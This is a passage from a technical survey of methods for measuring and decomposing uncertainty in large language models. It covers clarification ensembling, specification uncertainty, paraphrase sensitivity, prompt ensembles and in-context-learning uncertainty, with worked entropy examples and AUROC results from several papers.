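Grouping answers by meaning treats any two answers as either the same or different. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025) argue that this is too coarse, since "extremely high", "somewhat high" and "moderate" temperatures differ by degree. They keep the clarifications but replace the entropy with von Neumann entropy, a measure from quantum theory that allows for partial similarity.

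To calculate the von Neumann entropy, a program turns each answer into a vector and builds a table of the similarities between answers, where each answer has a similarity of 1 with itself. It divides the table by the number of answers and finds its eigenvalues, numbers that add up to 1 and describe how many distinct directions the answers take. The von Neumann entropy is the ordinary entropy of these eigenvalues. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Two unrelated answers (s = 0) give 1 bit and two identical ones give 0, as before, but two answers with a similarity of 0.8 give 0.469 bits.

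Subtracting the mean entropy from the entropy of the average still works, and Walha and colleagues prove that it does for any concave measure of uncertainty, one where a mixture is at least as uncertain as its components are on average. They claim to detect ambiguity and predict which answers are correct better than earlier methods do. One risk is that the vectors for "1915" and "1916" may be very similar, although at most one of the years can be right.

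### Entropy over intents

The INTENT-SIM method in Zhang and Choi's *Clarify When Necessary* (2023) also simulates the user's reply, but doesn't measure how that reply changes the answer. The model writes one clarifying question, then generates ten replies as if it were the user. A second model groups replies that mean the same thing, and the score is the entropy of the groups. For example, given a prompt about how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, the model wrote a question about whether the user meant awards won or nominations. Of the simulated replies, 80% chose awards won and 20% chose nominations, which gives a score of 0.72 bits.

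The score is the entropy of the intent, H(C | x). The gain from clarifying is

I(Y; C | x) = H(C | x) − H(C | Y, x)

The last term is the uncertainty about the intent that would remain if you knew the answer. It can't be negative, so the gain is at most the entropy of the intent, and it can be much smaller. Suppose a user asks whether a museum is open this weekend without naming the day. If both days are equally likely, the entropy of the intent is 1 bit. But if the museum is closed on both days, learning which day the user meant wouldn't change the answer, so the gain is 0. The gain is also 0 if the model doesn't know the opening hours and would guess 50–50 for either day.

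Zhang and Choi assume that each reply to a clarifying question leads to a different answer, which excludes the case where the museum is closed. The assumption doesn't exclude the case where the model doesn't know the hours, although they state that a system should ask only when the request is ambiguous and the model knows enough to use the reply.

They therefore tested how well the score identified examples where clarification would improve performance, which is harder than recognising ambiguity. They used GPT-3 and two LLaMA-2 models on question answering, translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another. INTENT-SIM had the highest AUROC in four of six combinations of model and task, but its scores were only 0.50 to 0.63. When GPT-3 could request clarification on 10% of the questions, choosing them by either INTENT-SIM or semantic entropy achieved 17% of the improvement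 from clarifying every question, compared with 10% for choosing at random. These models are several generations old, and newer ones might simulate users better.

### Separating intent, randomness and the model's own limits

Clarification ensembling divides uncertainty into the part that a clarification would remove and the part that would remain. Uncertainty may remain because the outcome is random even when the question is clear, or because the model does not know the answer. Vashurin and colleagues separate these two causes, dividing uncertainty into three parts.

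Their derivation starts from a penalty. Suppose a system gives each answer y a probability q(y), and its penalty is the surprise of the true answer, −log₂ q(y). If the true answers to this prompt follow a distribution p, the expected penalty is

−Σ p(y) log₂ q(y) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the expected penalty for the best possible system, one that predicts p exactly. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra penalty for predicting q instead. It is 0 exactly when q equals p, so improving the model can remove it. Vashurin and colleagues call this part epistemic.

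The best possible system still has only the prompt to go on. If it also knew the user's intent C, its expected penalty would fall from H(p) to the average entropy given the intent, H(Y | C). The difference is the mutual information between the answer and the intent, so the expected penalty has three parts:

expected penalty = H(Y | C) + I(Y; C) + KL(p ‖ q)

Vashurin and colleagues call I(Y; C) specification uncertainty and H(Y | C) residual aleatoric uncertainty. Asking the user reduces the specification part, and improving the model reduces the epistemic part. Neither reduces the residual part, so a system can avoid the risk it creates only by abstaining. The same derivation works for other penalties, as long as predicting the true distribution minimises the expected penalty.

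Nobody knows p, so the three parts have to be estimated from an ensemble. Vashurin and colleagues treat each model as a candidate for the truth and the average of all the models as the prediction. The total entropy then splits as

H(Y) = H(Y | C, Θ) + I(Y; C | Θ) + I(Y; Θ)

where Θ is the choice of model. In practice, this takes three entropies:

- the total entropy, after averaging over all models and clarifications
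- the mean entropy per model, after averaging each model's answers over the clarifications
- the mean entropy of the individual combinations of model and clarification.

The last of these is the residual part. The specification part is the mean per model minus the residual part, and the epistemic part is the total minus the mean per model.

The table below shows three cases, each with two models, two equally likely clarifications and two possible answers, A and B. Each cell in the middle columns gives the probabilities of A and B. The total entropy is 1 bit in every case.

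| Case | Model 1, clarification 1 | Model 1, clarification 2 | Model 2, clarification 1 | Model 2, clarification 2 | Specification | Residual | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0 |
| (b) | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| (c) | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

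In case (a), the clarification flips the answer, and the models agree on the answer under each clarification. Each model's average over the clarifications is 50–50, with an entropy of 1 bit, while each combination of model and clarification has an entropy of 0.469 bits. The difference, 0.531 bits, is the specification part, so asking the user would help. In case (b), the clarifications make no difference, but the models contradict each other. Each model's average has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the 0.531 bits of disagreement between models are epistemic. In case (c), every model predicts 50–50 whatever the user meant.

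The split misleads in a fourth arrangement. Suppose model 1 behaves as in case (a), but model 2 does the reverse, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 under clarification 1 and 0.9 and 0.1 under clarification 2. Each model's average is again 50–50, so the three parts are the same as in case (a). But the models' predictions now conflict on every clarified question, so the ensemble's prediction would still be 50–50 after the user replied. Vashurin and colleagues list an alternative formula that averages over the models first. It gives a specification part of 0 here, but it also sets the epistemic part to 0 in every case.

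### Finding unclear inputs and finding errors

Vashurin and colleagues tested the three parts on two datasets. AmbigQA requires models to answer questions from memory. CoQAR-U contains the 1,000 pairs of intact and damaged passages described earlier, where the damaged version lacks the sentences containing the answer. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote five clarifications for each input, by rewriting the question in AmbigQA and by inventing a plausible missing fact for the passage in CoQAR-U.

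The experiments used three ensembles. One consisted of five fine-tuned copies of Gemma 4 E2B, and another of five fine-tuned copies of the larger Gemma 4 E4B. Both are small open models from Google. Within each of these ensembles, the copies differed only in the order of their training examples. The third ensemble combined four models from different developers: Qwen2.5-Omni, Gemma 4 E4B, Phi-4-multimodal and MiniCPM-o. This table gives the AUROC for distinguishing damaged passages from intact ones, or ambiguous questions from clear ones.

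| Ensemble and data | Specification | Residual | Epistemic | Total entropy without clarifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma E2B, CoQAR-U | 0.781 | 0.537 | 0.521 | 0.734 |
| Gemma E2B, AmbigQA | 0.658 | 0.510 | 0.544 | 0.502 |
| Gemma E4B, CoQAR-U | 0.771 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.761 |
| Gemma E4B, AmbigQA | 0.668 | 0.507 | 0.546 | 0.487 |
| Four different models, CoQAR-U | 0.787 | 0.540 | 0.523 | 0.780 |
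| Four different models, AmbigQA | 0.602 | 0.535 | 0.440 | 0.500 |

Specification uncertainty has the highest AUROC in every row, but on the passages its lead over ordinary entropy is small. That lead is also less certain than it looks, because the results table lists 1,000 pairs of passages but, according to an appendix, the ensemble runs used a subsample of 100. With that few pairs, the margin of error on each AUROC would be about 0.06.

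The decomposition is more useful on AmbigQA, where ordinary entropy does no better than guessing, probably because the ensembles were much less accurate there. They answered 87% to 92% of the questions about intact passages correctly, so their answers rarely varied unless something was missing. On AmbigQA, they were right on only 23% to 36% of the clear questions, so their answers varied even when the question was clear.

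A single model is enough to get this benefit. When Vashurin and colleagues used each of the four models alone, specification uncertainty was again the best score for every model, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.78 on the passages and 0.55 to 0.64 on AmbigQA. It was also the best score when a speech program read the passages aloud (0.774, against 0.743 for ordinary entropy). In a test with images, grey patches hid 10% or 30% of the whole picture in one dataset and of the box around the main object in another. Specification uncertainty distinguished the larger patches from the smaller ones with AUROCs of 0.661 and 0.690 respectively, while no other score exceeded 0.59.

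The ranking changes when the task is to find wrong answers. For this test, Vashurin and colleagues used only intact passages and clear questions, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether the ensemble's answer was right.

| Ensemble and data | Specification | Residual | Epistemic | Total entropy without clarifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma E2B, CoQAR-U | 0.563 | 0.729 | 0.657 | 0.769 |
| Gemma E2B, AmbigQA | 0.528 | 0.810 | 0.683 | 0.844 |
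| Gemma E4B, CoQAR-U | 0.660 | 0.754 | 0.615 | 0.781 |
| Gemma E4B, AmbigQA | 0.554 | 0.774 | 0.680 | 0.836 |
| Four different models, CoQAR-U | 0.546 | 0.708 | 0.673 | 0.752 |
| Four different models, AmbigQA | 0.723 | 0.720 | 0.543 | 0.769 |

Specification uncertainty is usually a poor guide to errors here, as expected for inputs with nothing missing. The residual part is the best of the three in five of the six rows, but ordinary entropy, which requires no clarifications, beats every part in every row. In one row, Gemma E4B on the passages, the total entropy after averaging over clarifications does even better, at 0.797. An operator who only wants to catch mistakes on clear questions therefore has little reason to use clarifications.

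Hou and colleagues had reported a better result for catching mistakes. On 200 factual questions, total entropy had an AUROC of 0.723 with their method and 0.638 without it. But for this test they told the clarifier to rephrase the question, so the improvement may have come from varying the wording.

The epistemic part has had the least convincing test. It should be high for inputs unlike anything in the training data, but only a large language model's developers know what that data contains. Vashurin and colleagues therefore tested it on 20 image classifiers, using photographs partly covered by patches and artistic renderings of objects. With small or medium patches, the epistemic and residual parts were about equally good at picking out the renderings. The epistemic part was clearly better only with the largest patches, where its AUROC was 0.640, against 0.459 for the residual part.

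### Three names for the gain from clarifying

For a single model, the epistemic part is 0 and the specification part equals the gain in clarification ensembling, but researchers use three different names for this number.

| | Gain from clarifying | Entropy left after clarifying, for one model |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues; Walha and colleagues | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues | Epistemic | Aleatoric, unless another experiment would reduce it |
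| Vashurin and colleagues | Specification, a part of aleatoric | Residual aleatoric |

Hou and colleagues call the gain aleatoric because a model can't learn from training which country the user means. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call it epistemic because asking the user would reduce it. Vashurin and colleagues agree that it is aleatoric for a system that has only the prompt, but they give it a separate name because a reply from the user would remove it. The three groups disagree only about the name, since they all accept that the user can remove this uncertainty and training can't. "Specification uncertainty" is the safest name because, unlike "aleatoric" and "epistemic", it can't be mistaken for its opposite.

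A more substantial dispute is whether the remainder, the entropy left after clarification, is epistemic. Vashurin and colleagues object that it can be large even when the model is perfect. If a user asks how a particular fair coin will land, a perfect model's answers have 1 bit of entropy after any clarification. Calling that bit epistemic would wrongly suggest that the model could be improved, when the right response is to abstain. Hou and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They acknowledge that calling the remainder epistemic depends on assuming that ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty, which departs from the traditional definition.

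On factual questions, that assumption is reasonable, and the results of Vashurin and colleagues suggest that the remainder is mostly ignorance. The clear AmbigQA questions have one correct answer each, so their true residual uncertainty is close to 0. Yet the estimated residual part predicted errors on these questions well above chance, with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.81. We would expect this pattern if a model spreads its answers when it lacks the relevant knowledge, but not if the spread were pure chance. The label "residual aleatoric" would be accurate if the models were perfect. In an actual model, the term also includes any ignorance that shows up as spread within each model rather than as disagreement between models.

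### What the answers alone can't show

Neither side could settle the matter by collecting more questions and answers because, as noted earlier, a 50–50 split between two answers can come from chance or from ambiguity. It can also come from a mixture of the two, as in the middle row of this table for a prompt with two equally likely readings:

| Chance of A under reading 1 / reading 2 | Specification (bits) | Residual (bits) |
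|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.531 | 0.469 |
| 1 / 0 | 1 | 0 |

The question–answer pairs look the same in all three rows, so information about what people mean has to come from labelled intents, as in AmbigQA, or from a language model's guesses. Vashurin and colleagues note that the estimate of specification uncertainty can be too low if the clarifier's guesses cover too narrow a range, and too high if it proposes implausible readings.

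The clarifier, GPT-5.6 Luna, can also determine the result by itself. Its instructions allowed it to leave an input unchanged if nothing was missing. If it does this all five times, the specification part is exactly 0, whatever the answering model does. The AUROCs for specification uncertainty therefore partly reflect how well GPT-5.6 Luna recognises an incomplete input. Comparing them with results based only on whether it changed the input would show how much the answering models add.

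A strong clarifier may also give the smaller models knowledge they lack. Averaging over clarifications raised the E2B ensemble's accuracy on clear AmbigQA questions from 22.5% to 32.7%, and the other two ensembles improved by 9 and 6 percentage points. Because these questions were already clear, the gains did not come from supplying missing intent. The instructions asked for details based on real-world facts, so the rewritten questions may have contained facts that the smaller models lacked. Averaging over five versions may instead have produced better answers by itself. If added facts caused the gains, some of the measured specification uncertainty comes from the smaller models' lack of knowledge.

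In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) try to find the source of uncertainty without generating clarifications. They take questions on which a model's ten answers vary widely and give the question and answers to a second model, OpenAI's o1-mini, which classifies the cause as an ambiguous question, missing knowledge or both. For example, when asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, a model sometimes named Robert Borden, who served until July, and sometimes Arthur Meighen, who took office that month. The explanations show that the answers varied because "in 1920" was ambiguous, not because the model lacked knowledge.

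This is consistent with the argument about question–answer pairs. If two names each appeared five times out of ten, those counts alone would give no information about the cause of the split. The second model infers the cause from the explanations that come with the names and from what it has learned about how people use phrases like "in 1920".

To test the labels, Nan and colleagues clarified all the questions and measured how far the entropy fell. For Llama 3 8B on AmbigQA, it fell by 37% for questions labelled ambiguous, 24% for those labelled as missing knowledge and 28% for those labelled as both. The ranking was the same for GPT-3.5 and on a set of school science questions, but the differences were sometimes only a few percentage points. Some of the fall would probably have occurred without clarification, because the questions were chosen for having unusually varied answers in a sample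 of ten, and the answers to such questions tend to vary less when sampled again. Nan and colleagues acknowledge that there are no true labels for the source of a model's uncertainty, so their test can't show how often the second model's diagnosis was right.

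## How is uncertainty due to the wording of the prompt measured?

"Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" are paraphrases, so they have the same correct answer. But a clarification can change the correct answer, as when the user says that "this country" means France. If a model's answers change between paraphrases, the fault lies with the model rather than the request, so asking the user what they meant won't help.

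This variation is called paraphrase uncertainty. Users rarely notice it, because they normally write only one version of a question.

### Comparing answers across paraphrases

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 with one wording of a question, 0.90 with another and 0.10 with a third. A user who tried only the first wording would see 95% and have little reason to doubt the answer. The average over the three wordings is 0.65, with an entropy of 0.934 bits. The separate distributions have a mean entropy of 0.408 bits. The difference, 0.526 bits, is the paraphrase uncertainty, or the mutual information between the answer Y and the wording W:

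H(Y) = H(Y | W) + I(Y; W)

This is the ensemble decomposition with wordings in place of parameter settings. However, the system already has the user's wording, and the wording carries no information about the correct answer. A perfect model would have a paraphrase uncertainty of 0, so any positive value indicates a defect. A developer can address the defect by training a better model or averaging the answers over several wordings. Averaging doesn't always help, since only one of the wordings might lead the model to the right answer.

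*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats sensitivity to wording as a kind of overfitting, in which the model has learned what text follows a particular string of words rather than what answers fit its meaning. The paper defines the model's answer distribution for a meaning as the unweighted average over all its wordings, and estimates it from a sample of paraphrases. This assumes that every wording is equally likely, but people use some wordings more often than others.

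They measure spread by variance rather than entropy, which avoids having to sort answers into groups. A program turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and adds up the variance along all the vector's coordinates. Like entropy, the total splits into an average within wordings and a part between them. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the example gives:

| | Entropy (bits) | Variance |
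|---|---|---|
| Average within a wording | 0.408 | 0.076 |
| Between wordings | 0.526 | 0.152 |
| Total | 0.934 | 0.228 |

Cox and colleagues then asked how best to spend a fixed number of answers. They gave GPT-3.5 the first 1,000 questions from the validation sets of TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries. For each question they collected six or twelve answers, spread over different numbers of paraphrases. The table shows how well the total variance ranked wrong answers above right ones. (Cox and colleagues call these figures calibration, but they are AUROCs.)

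| Wordings × answers per wording | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 6 | 0.790 | 0.668 |
| 2 × 3 | 0.829 | 0.682 |
| 3 × 2 | 0.843 | 0.689 |
| 6 × 1 | 0.849 | 0.696 |
| 1 × 12 | 0.835 | 0.692 |
| 4 × 3 | 0.874 | 0.711 |
| 6 × 2 | 0.864 | 0.720 |

Sampling one answer to each of six wordings works at least as well as sampling twelve answers to one wording. Semantic entropy also improves on TriviaQA, from 0.756 with one wording to 0.803 with six. This makes it more plausible that rephrasing explains the clarification ensembling result of Hou and colleagues, who told their clarifier to rephrase factual questions and found errors more reliably.

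Raising the temperature also improved the AUROC but, unlike paraphrasing, made the answers less accurate. Paraphrasing helped more than adding irrelevant tokens to the question or changing the system message, which holds the model's general instructions.

Separating the variance between wordings from the variance within them adds little to error detection. On TriviaQA, with four wordings and three answers per wording, the AUROC was 0.870 for the variance between wordings, 0.869 for the variance within them and 0.874 for the total. An operator who wants to catch errors can use the total variance across several wordings.

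### Does training a chatbot make it more sensitive to wording?

Cox and colleagues measure a model's sensitivity to wording by the share of variance that lies between wordings, which is 67% in the example above. Small samples inflate this share, just as they inflate the gain from clarifying. Cox and colleagues expect even a model that ignores the wording to have a share of about one divided by the number of answers per wording.

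They compared the base version of Llama 2 7B, which simply continues text, with the chat version, which has had further training (post-training) to make it an assistant. On TriviaQA, with two wordings and six answers each, the share was 34% for the base model and 38% for the chat model, against an expected 16.7%. They conclude that post-training may make a model overfit to wording.

The formula for the share weakens this evidence. To avoid dividing by zero, it adds small constants that give any question with no variation a share of 50%. If the reported figures are averages over questions, as the definition suggests, a model that ignored wording but gave the same answer all twelve times to half the questions would score about 33%. With six wordings and two answers each, the expected share for a model that ignores wording is also 50%, so questions with no variation no longer distort the comparison.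 The base and chat models then scored 52.8% and 53.5% on TriviaQA, and 53.4% and 54.6% on Natural Questions, which are small differences.

The AUROCs are better evidence. Spreading twelve answers over six wordings instead of one raised the chat model's AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836 on TriviaQA and from 0.681 to 0.731 on Natural Questions. The base model's AUROC rose by less than 0.01 on both datasets. The chat model probably repeats its answers more when the wording stays the same, so changing the wording reveals uncertainty that repeated runs miss. These models are old, and current ones may behave differently.

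### Scoring perturbed prompts

*Inv-Entropy* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes SPUQ (Gao and colleagues, 2024) as a method that randomly changes both the phrasing of the prompt and the sampling temperature, then combines the variation in the outputs into one score. The score can flag an unstable answer, but a high score may come from the temperature rather than the phrasing.

Song and colleagues give a mathematical reason for perturbing prompts. Let f be a function that always gives the correct output and g the model's approximation of it. If you change the input only in directions where f stays constant, any change in g is an error. They prove that, for small random changes with variance σ² in each direction,

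variance of g ≈ σ² × (steepness of g)² × sin²θ

where θ is the angle between the directions in which f and g rise fastest. But if g always equals f plus 5, then θ is 0 and so is the variance, although every output is wrong. The equivalent in a language model is a confident error that survives every paraphrase.

Their own score, Inv-Entropy, works backwards from the answers to the prompts:

1. A language model writes nine paraphrases, which makes ten wordings with the original.
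2. The model being tested answers each wording.
3. A program makes one table of the similarities between wordings and another of the similarities between answers. It rescales each row to add up to 1.
4. It multiplies the answer table by the wording table. Each row of the result gives, for one answer, a probability for each wording that might have led to it.
5. For each answer, it takes the probability p of the wording that actually led to it, and adds up −p log p over all ten.

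The model answers each wording several times, and the program averages the score over random selections of these answers.

Suppose every pair of wordings is equally similar. The table shows the score the formula gives when all ten answers are identical and when they have nothing in common.

| Similarity between wordings | Score (bits), identical answers | Score (bits), unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|
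| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| 0.95 | 3.32 | 3.41 |
| 0.8 | 3.32 | 3.70 |
| 0.5 | 3.32 | 4.47 |

If the program rates the wordings as perfect paraphrases, the answers have no effect on the score. The less similar it rates them, the more the answers affect the score. In practice the measured similarities are below 1, so the method works, but it relies on differences between prompts that are supposed to mean the same thing.

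With GPT-3.5 and ordinary paraphrases, Inv-Entropy had AUROCs for detecting errors of 0.695 to 0.788 on five datasets, compared with 0.518 to 0.679 for semantic entropy. The size of this lead is uncertain, because semantic entropy scored only 0.579 on TriviaQA here, far below the 0.756 that Cox and colleagues got from another GPT-3.5 set-up with six answers to one wording. Working backwards from answers to prompts also made little difference on TriviaQA, where a version that works forwards scored 0.786, against 0.788 for the full method. The gap was wider on the other datasets.

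Song and colleagues also propose a test that does not need reference answers. It measures how often an uncertainty score rises at every step as the temperature increases. Across four temperatures on TriviaQA, Inv-Entropy rose at every step for 19% of questions, and semantic entropy for 4%. Semantic entropy takes only a few distinct values in a small sample, so it often stays the same between two temperatures, which the test counts as a failure. The test therefore favors scores that can take many distinct values, whether or not they detect errors.

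### Choosing a template

Developers often place many inputs into one fixed template, such as "Review: … Is this review positive or negative?". *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* (Sorensen et al., 2022) chooses among templates by the mutual information between the input and the model's output. This method applies the entropy formula differently, keeping the wording fixed and averaging over inputs.

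Suppose half of a set of reviews are positive. With one template, the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for the positive reviews and 0.1 for the negative ones. These are the same probabilities as for the two disagreeing parameter settings at the start of the report, so the mutual information is again 0.531 bits. With another template, the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for every review. The model is just as confident, but the mutual information is 0 because the output doesn't depend on the review.

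Sorensen and colleagues report that, with their largest model, this method achieved 90% of the improvement from an average template to the best one, without any labelled data. However, a template that made the model swap the two labels would also score 0.531 bits, so the method would miss that error. The score also describes a template over a whole set of inputs, so a system can't use it to decide whether to trust one particular answer.

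### Uncertainty from worked examples

A prompt can also include worked examples, such as sentences with their emotions labelled, from which the model infers the task (in-context learning). *Uncertainty Quantification for In-Context Learning of Large Language Models* (Ling, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the answer depends on the choice of examples. Llama 2 models classified each text several times with different sets of examples. The entropy of the averaged prediction again splits into two parts: the entropy with a fixed set of examples, averaged over the sets, and the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of set.

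Ling and colleagues call the mutual information aleatoric because the examples are data. They call the mean entropy epistemic because they attribute it to the model and its settings. In *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025) call these definitions non-standard, and the formulas show that the labels are reversed. Both groups calculate the mutual information between the answer and a hidden variable that describes the task, but Jayasekera and colleagues call it epistemic because more examples would reduce it. They are right by the usual definition, since an operator can supply more or better examples.

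The way Ling and colleagues estimate the mean entropy is also a problem. They want it to reflect uncertainty about the model's parameters, but they use beam search, which finds several likely outputs from one model and so can't show what a different set of weights would predict.

The uncertainty that remains for a given set of examples predicted errors better than the other part, with a higher AUROC in 26 of 30 cases across five datasets, three model sizes and two ways of choosing examples. This matches the results for clarifications, where the remaining entropy predicted errors better than the gain did.

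Ling and colleagues also asked a 13-billion-parameter model to classify emotions after giving it irrelevant examples, which showed whether sentences were grammatical. Mutual information measures the effect of the examples, but its AUROC for telling irrelevant examples from relevant ones was only 0.607, against 0.941 for the mean entropy. This is probably because every set of irrelevant examples is equally unhelpful, so the model is unsure whichever set it sees, and changing the set makes little difference. Low mutual information therefore doesn't mean that the examples are good.

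Jayasekera and colleagues ask how much uncertainty additional examples would remove. In theory, answering this requires the probability of every possible task given the examples so far, which a language model doesn't provide. They instead add one more question to the examples, have the model answer it, and measure the entropy of the answer to the original question, averaged over the possible answers to the added one. One extra example can't remove more uncertainty than complete knowledge of the task would, so this average is an upper limit on the aleatoric part. Subtracting it from the total gives a lower limit on the epistemic part.

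The two parameter settings from the earlier example gave A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and had 0.531 bits of epistemic uncertainty out of a total of 1 bit. If the added question is the original question itself and the model answers A, the probability of the first setting rises to 0.9, and the probability that the next answer is A rises to 0.82. The remaining entropy is 0.680 bits, so the method gives 0.320 bits of epistemic uncertainty. Jayasekera and colleagues try many added questions and keep the one that gives the tightest limit.

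The method works only if the model updates consistently. The order of the examples shouldn't matter, so Jayasekera and colleagues average over several orders. The prediction without the added question should also equal the average prediction with it, because otherwise the entropy gap isn't a true information gain. They discard added questions that violate this condition by too much, but concede that passing these checks doesn't guarantee that the model reasons consistently.

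On artificial problems, the epistemic part fell as examples were added and the aleatoric part stayed roughly stable, as they should. The test on real questions used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and the task was to recognise questions from a different dataset than the examples. The epistemic part did better than total entropy in four of six dataset pairings, but its AUROC was below 0.5 in three of the six.

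They also tested a game in which a program repeatedly chooses among five buttons with unknown chances of a reward. The program favours buttons with a high expected reward or high uncertainty, so it can waste turns on a button whose outcome is just random. Using epistemic variance rather than total variance brought the program closer to the best possible result in all six settings in the worst 30% of runs, and in four of the six when averaged over all runs.

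### A probability distribution over prompts

Averaging over paraphrases gives each one equal weight. Bayesian Prompt Ensembles instead learn a weight w for each prompt, as Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation*, explain. The prediction for an input x is

P(Y | x) = Σ w_i P(Y | x, prompt i)

If the three wordings in the first example are given weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.65 to 0.85, and the mutual information falls from 0.526 to 0.250 bits. The weights don't change how sensitive the model is to wording, so the lower figure describes the weighted system, not the model.

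In *Textual Bayes* (2025), Ross and colleagues go further and treat the prompt as the parameter of a statistical model. They start with a prior probability for each possible prompt and update it using a small set of labelled examples, so that prompts that predict the labels well become more probable. There are too many possible prompts to calculate the updated distribution directly, so they sample from it using the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for this problem. A language model proposes a revision of the current prompt, and the program accepts or rejects it depending on how probable it is compared with the current one. In the simplest form of the algorithm, the program always accepts a more probable prompt, and accepts one that is half as probable half the time. After many rounds, the prompts it has visited approximate a sample from the updated distribution. Ross and colleagues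 report better accuracy and better uncertainty estimates on several benchmarks.

The prompts in such a distribution can give different instructions rather than paraphrase each other. One might tell the model to reason step by step and another to answer briefly, and one can be better than the other. Disagreement between these prompts is much closer to parameter uncertainty than disagreement between paraphrases is, because more labelled examples would show which prompts to trust but wouldn't make a model treat two paraphrases alike.

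### Do paraphrases reveal ambiguity?

Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, propose three scores for three sources of uncertainty. Each is the semantic entropy of five answers, with one source varying and the others fixed:

- For "input ambiguity", the model answers five paraphrases, always choosing the most likely token.
- For "knowledge gaps", five LoRA versions of the model, trained with different random seeds, answer the original question.
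- For "decoding randomness", one model answers the original question five times with random sampling.

Taparia and colleagues suggest a different remedy for each source, such as asking a clarifying question, searching for information or changing the sampling method. They note that the sources interact, so the scores don't add up to a total. The table gives the AUROC for predicting errors on TriviaQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

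| Dataset and model | Input ambiguity | Knowledge gaps | Decoding randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma 3 27B | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 0.518 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
| GSM8K, Gemma 3 27B | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.383 |

For the larger model on TriviaQA, changing the wording was more informative than repeating the question, as Cox and colleagues would predict. No score works well on the mathematics problems. Two of Gemma's scores are below 0.5, meaning that its wrong answers tended to look more certain than its right ones. It is unclear how Taparia and colleagues identified the wrong answers, because the main text describes a test of word overlap and the appendix describes a test of whether the two answers imply each other.

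On TriviaQA, the scores for knowledge gaps are close to guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones, but missing knowledge may still matter there. The five versions share the same pre-trained weights and had only one pass over the same training data. If they nearly always agreed, their score would be close to 0 for both right and wrong answers.

The name "input ambiguity" is misleading, because the score measures paraphrase uncertainty. Taparia and colleagues asked GPT-5-nano for paraphrases that preserve the original meaning. A faithful paraphrase of an ambiguous question is still ambiguous, and a model that always picks the same reading will give the same answer to every paraphrase, so the score is 0. The score can also be high when the question is clear. In their own example, the question is which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10 December 1993. The score is 0.72, but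 the date leaves so little room for misunderstanding that asking the user to clarify would be pointless. Taparia and colleagues tested whether the score predicts errors, but not whether it distinguishes ambiguous questions from clear ones.

*A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (Herbold and Lemmerich, 2026) separates three stages at which uncertainty enters. A person turns an intention into a prompt, the model turns the prompt into a response, and a reader or another program interprets the response. Someone who wants to know the capital of Scotland might type a full question or just "capital scotland". The model might then reply "Edinburgh" or "Glasgow", and two readers might understand a longer reply differently.

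Herbold and Lemmerich represent all possible prompts, responses and interpretations as one tree, with a probability on each branch. A researcher defines a measure of uncertainty by stating which branches to compare and which texts count as equivalent. Ordinary semantic entropy fixes the prompt and varies the response. Taparia and colleagues' paraphrase score varies the prompt and fixes the way the model generates its response, while Cox and colleagues vary both. The tree starts from a fixed intention, so it can include paraphrases but not clarifications, which change the intention.

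Herbold and Lemmerich drop the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty because the calculation is generally the same for both. This would have avoided the dispute over Ling and colleagues' labels, but a system would still have to determine whether asking the user would help. Their framework also shows that researchers have given little formal attention to the interpretation stage, which matters when one program acts on another's output.

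### The cost of extra runs and the choice of paraphraser

Answering six wordings of a question once each takes as many runs of the model as answering one wording six times. The only extra step is writing the paraphrases, and Taparia and colleagues requested all five in a single prompt. All of these methods still take several times as much computation as answering once. Inv-Entropy uses ten wordings and several answers to each, although Song and colleagues found that one answer per wording often performed nearly as well as the full method.

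To avoid the repeated runs, Nemani and colleagues trained a second model, the student, to imitate a Bayesian Prompt Ensemble in one run. On four text classification tasks with Mistral 7B, the ensemble took 11 to 36 times as long as the student. On a set of Amazon reviews, for example, the ensemble took 4,336 seconds and the student took 252.

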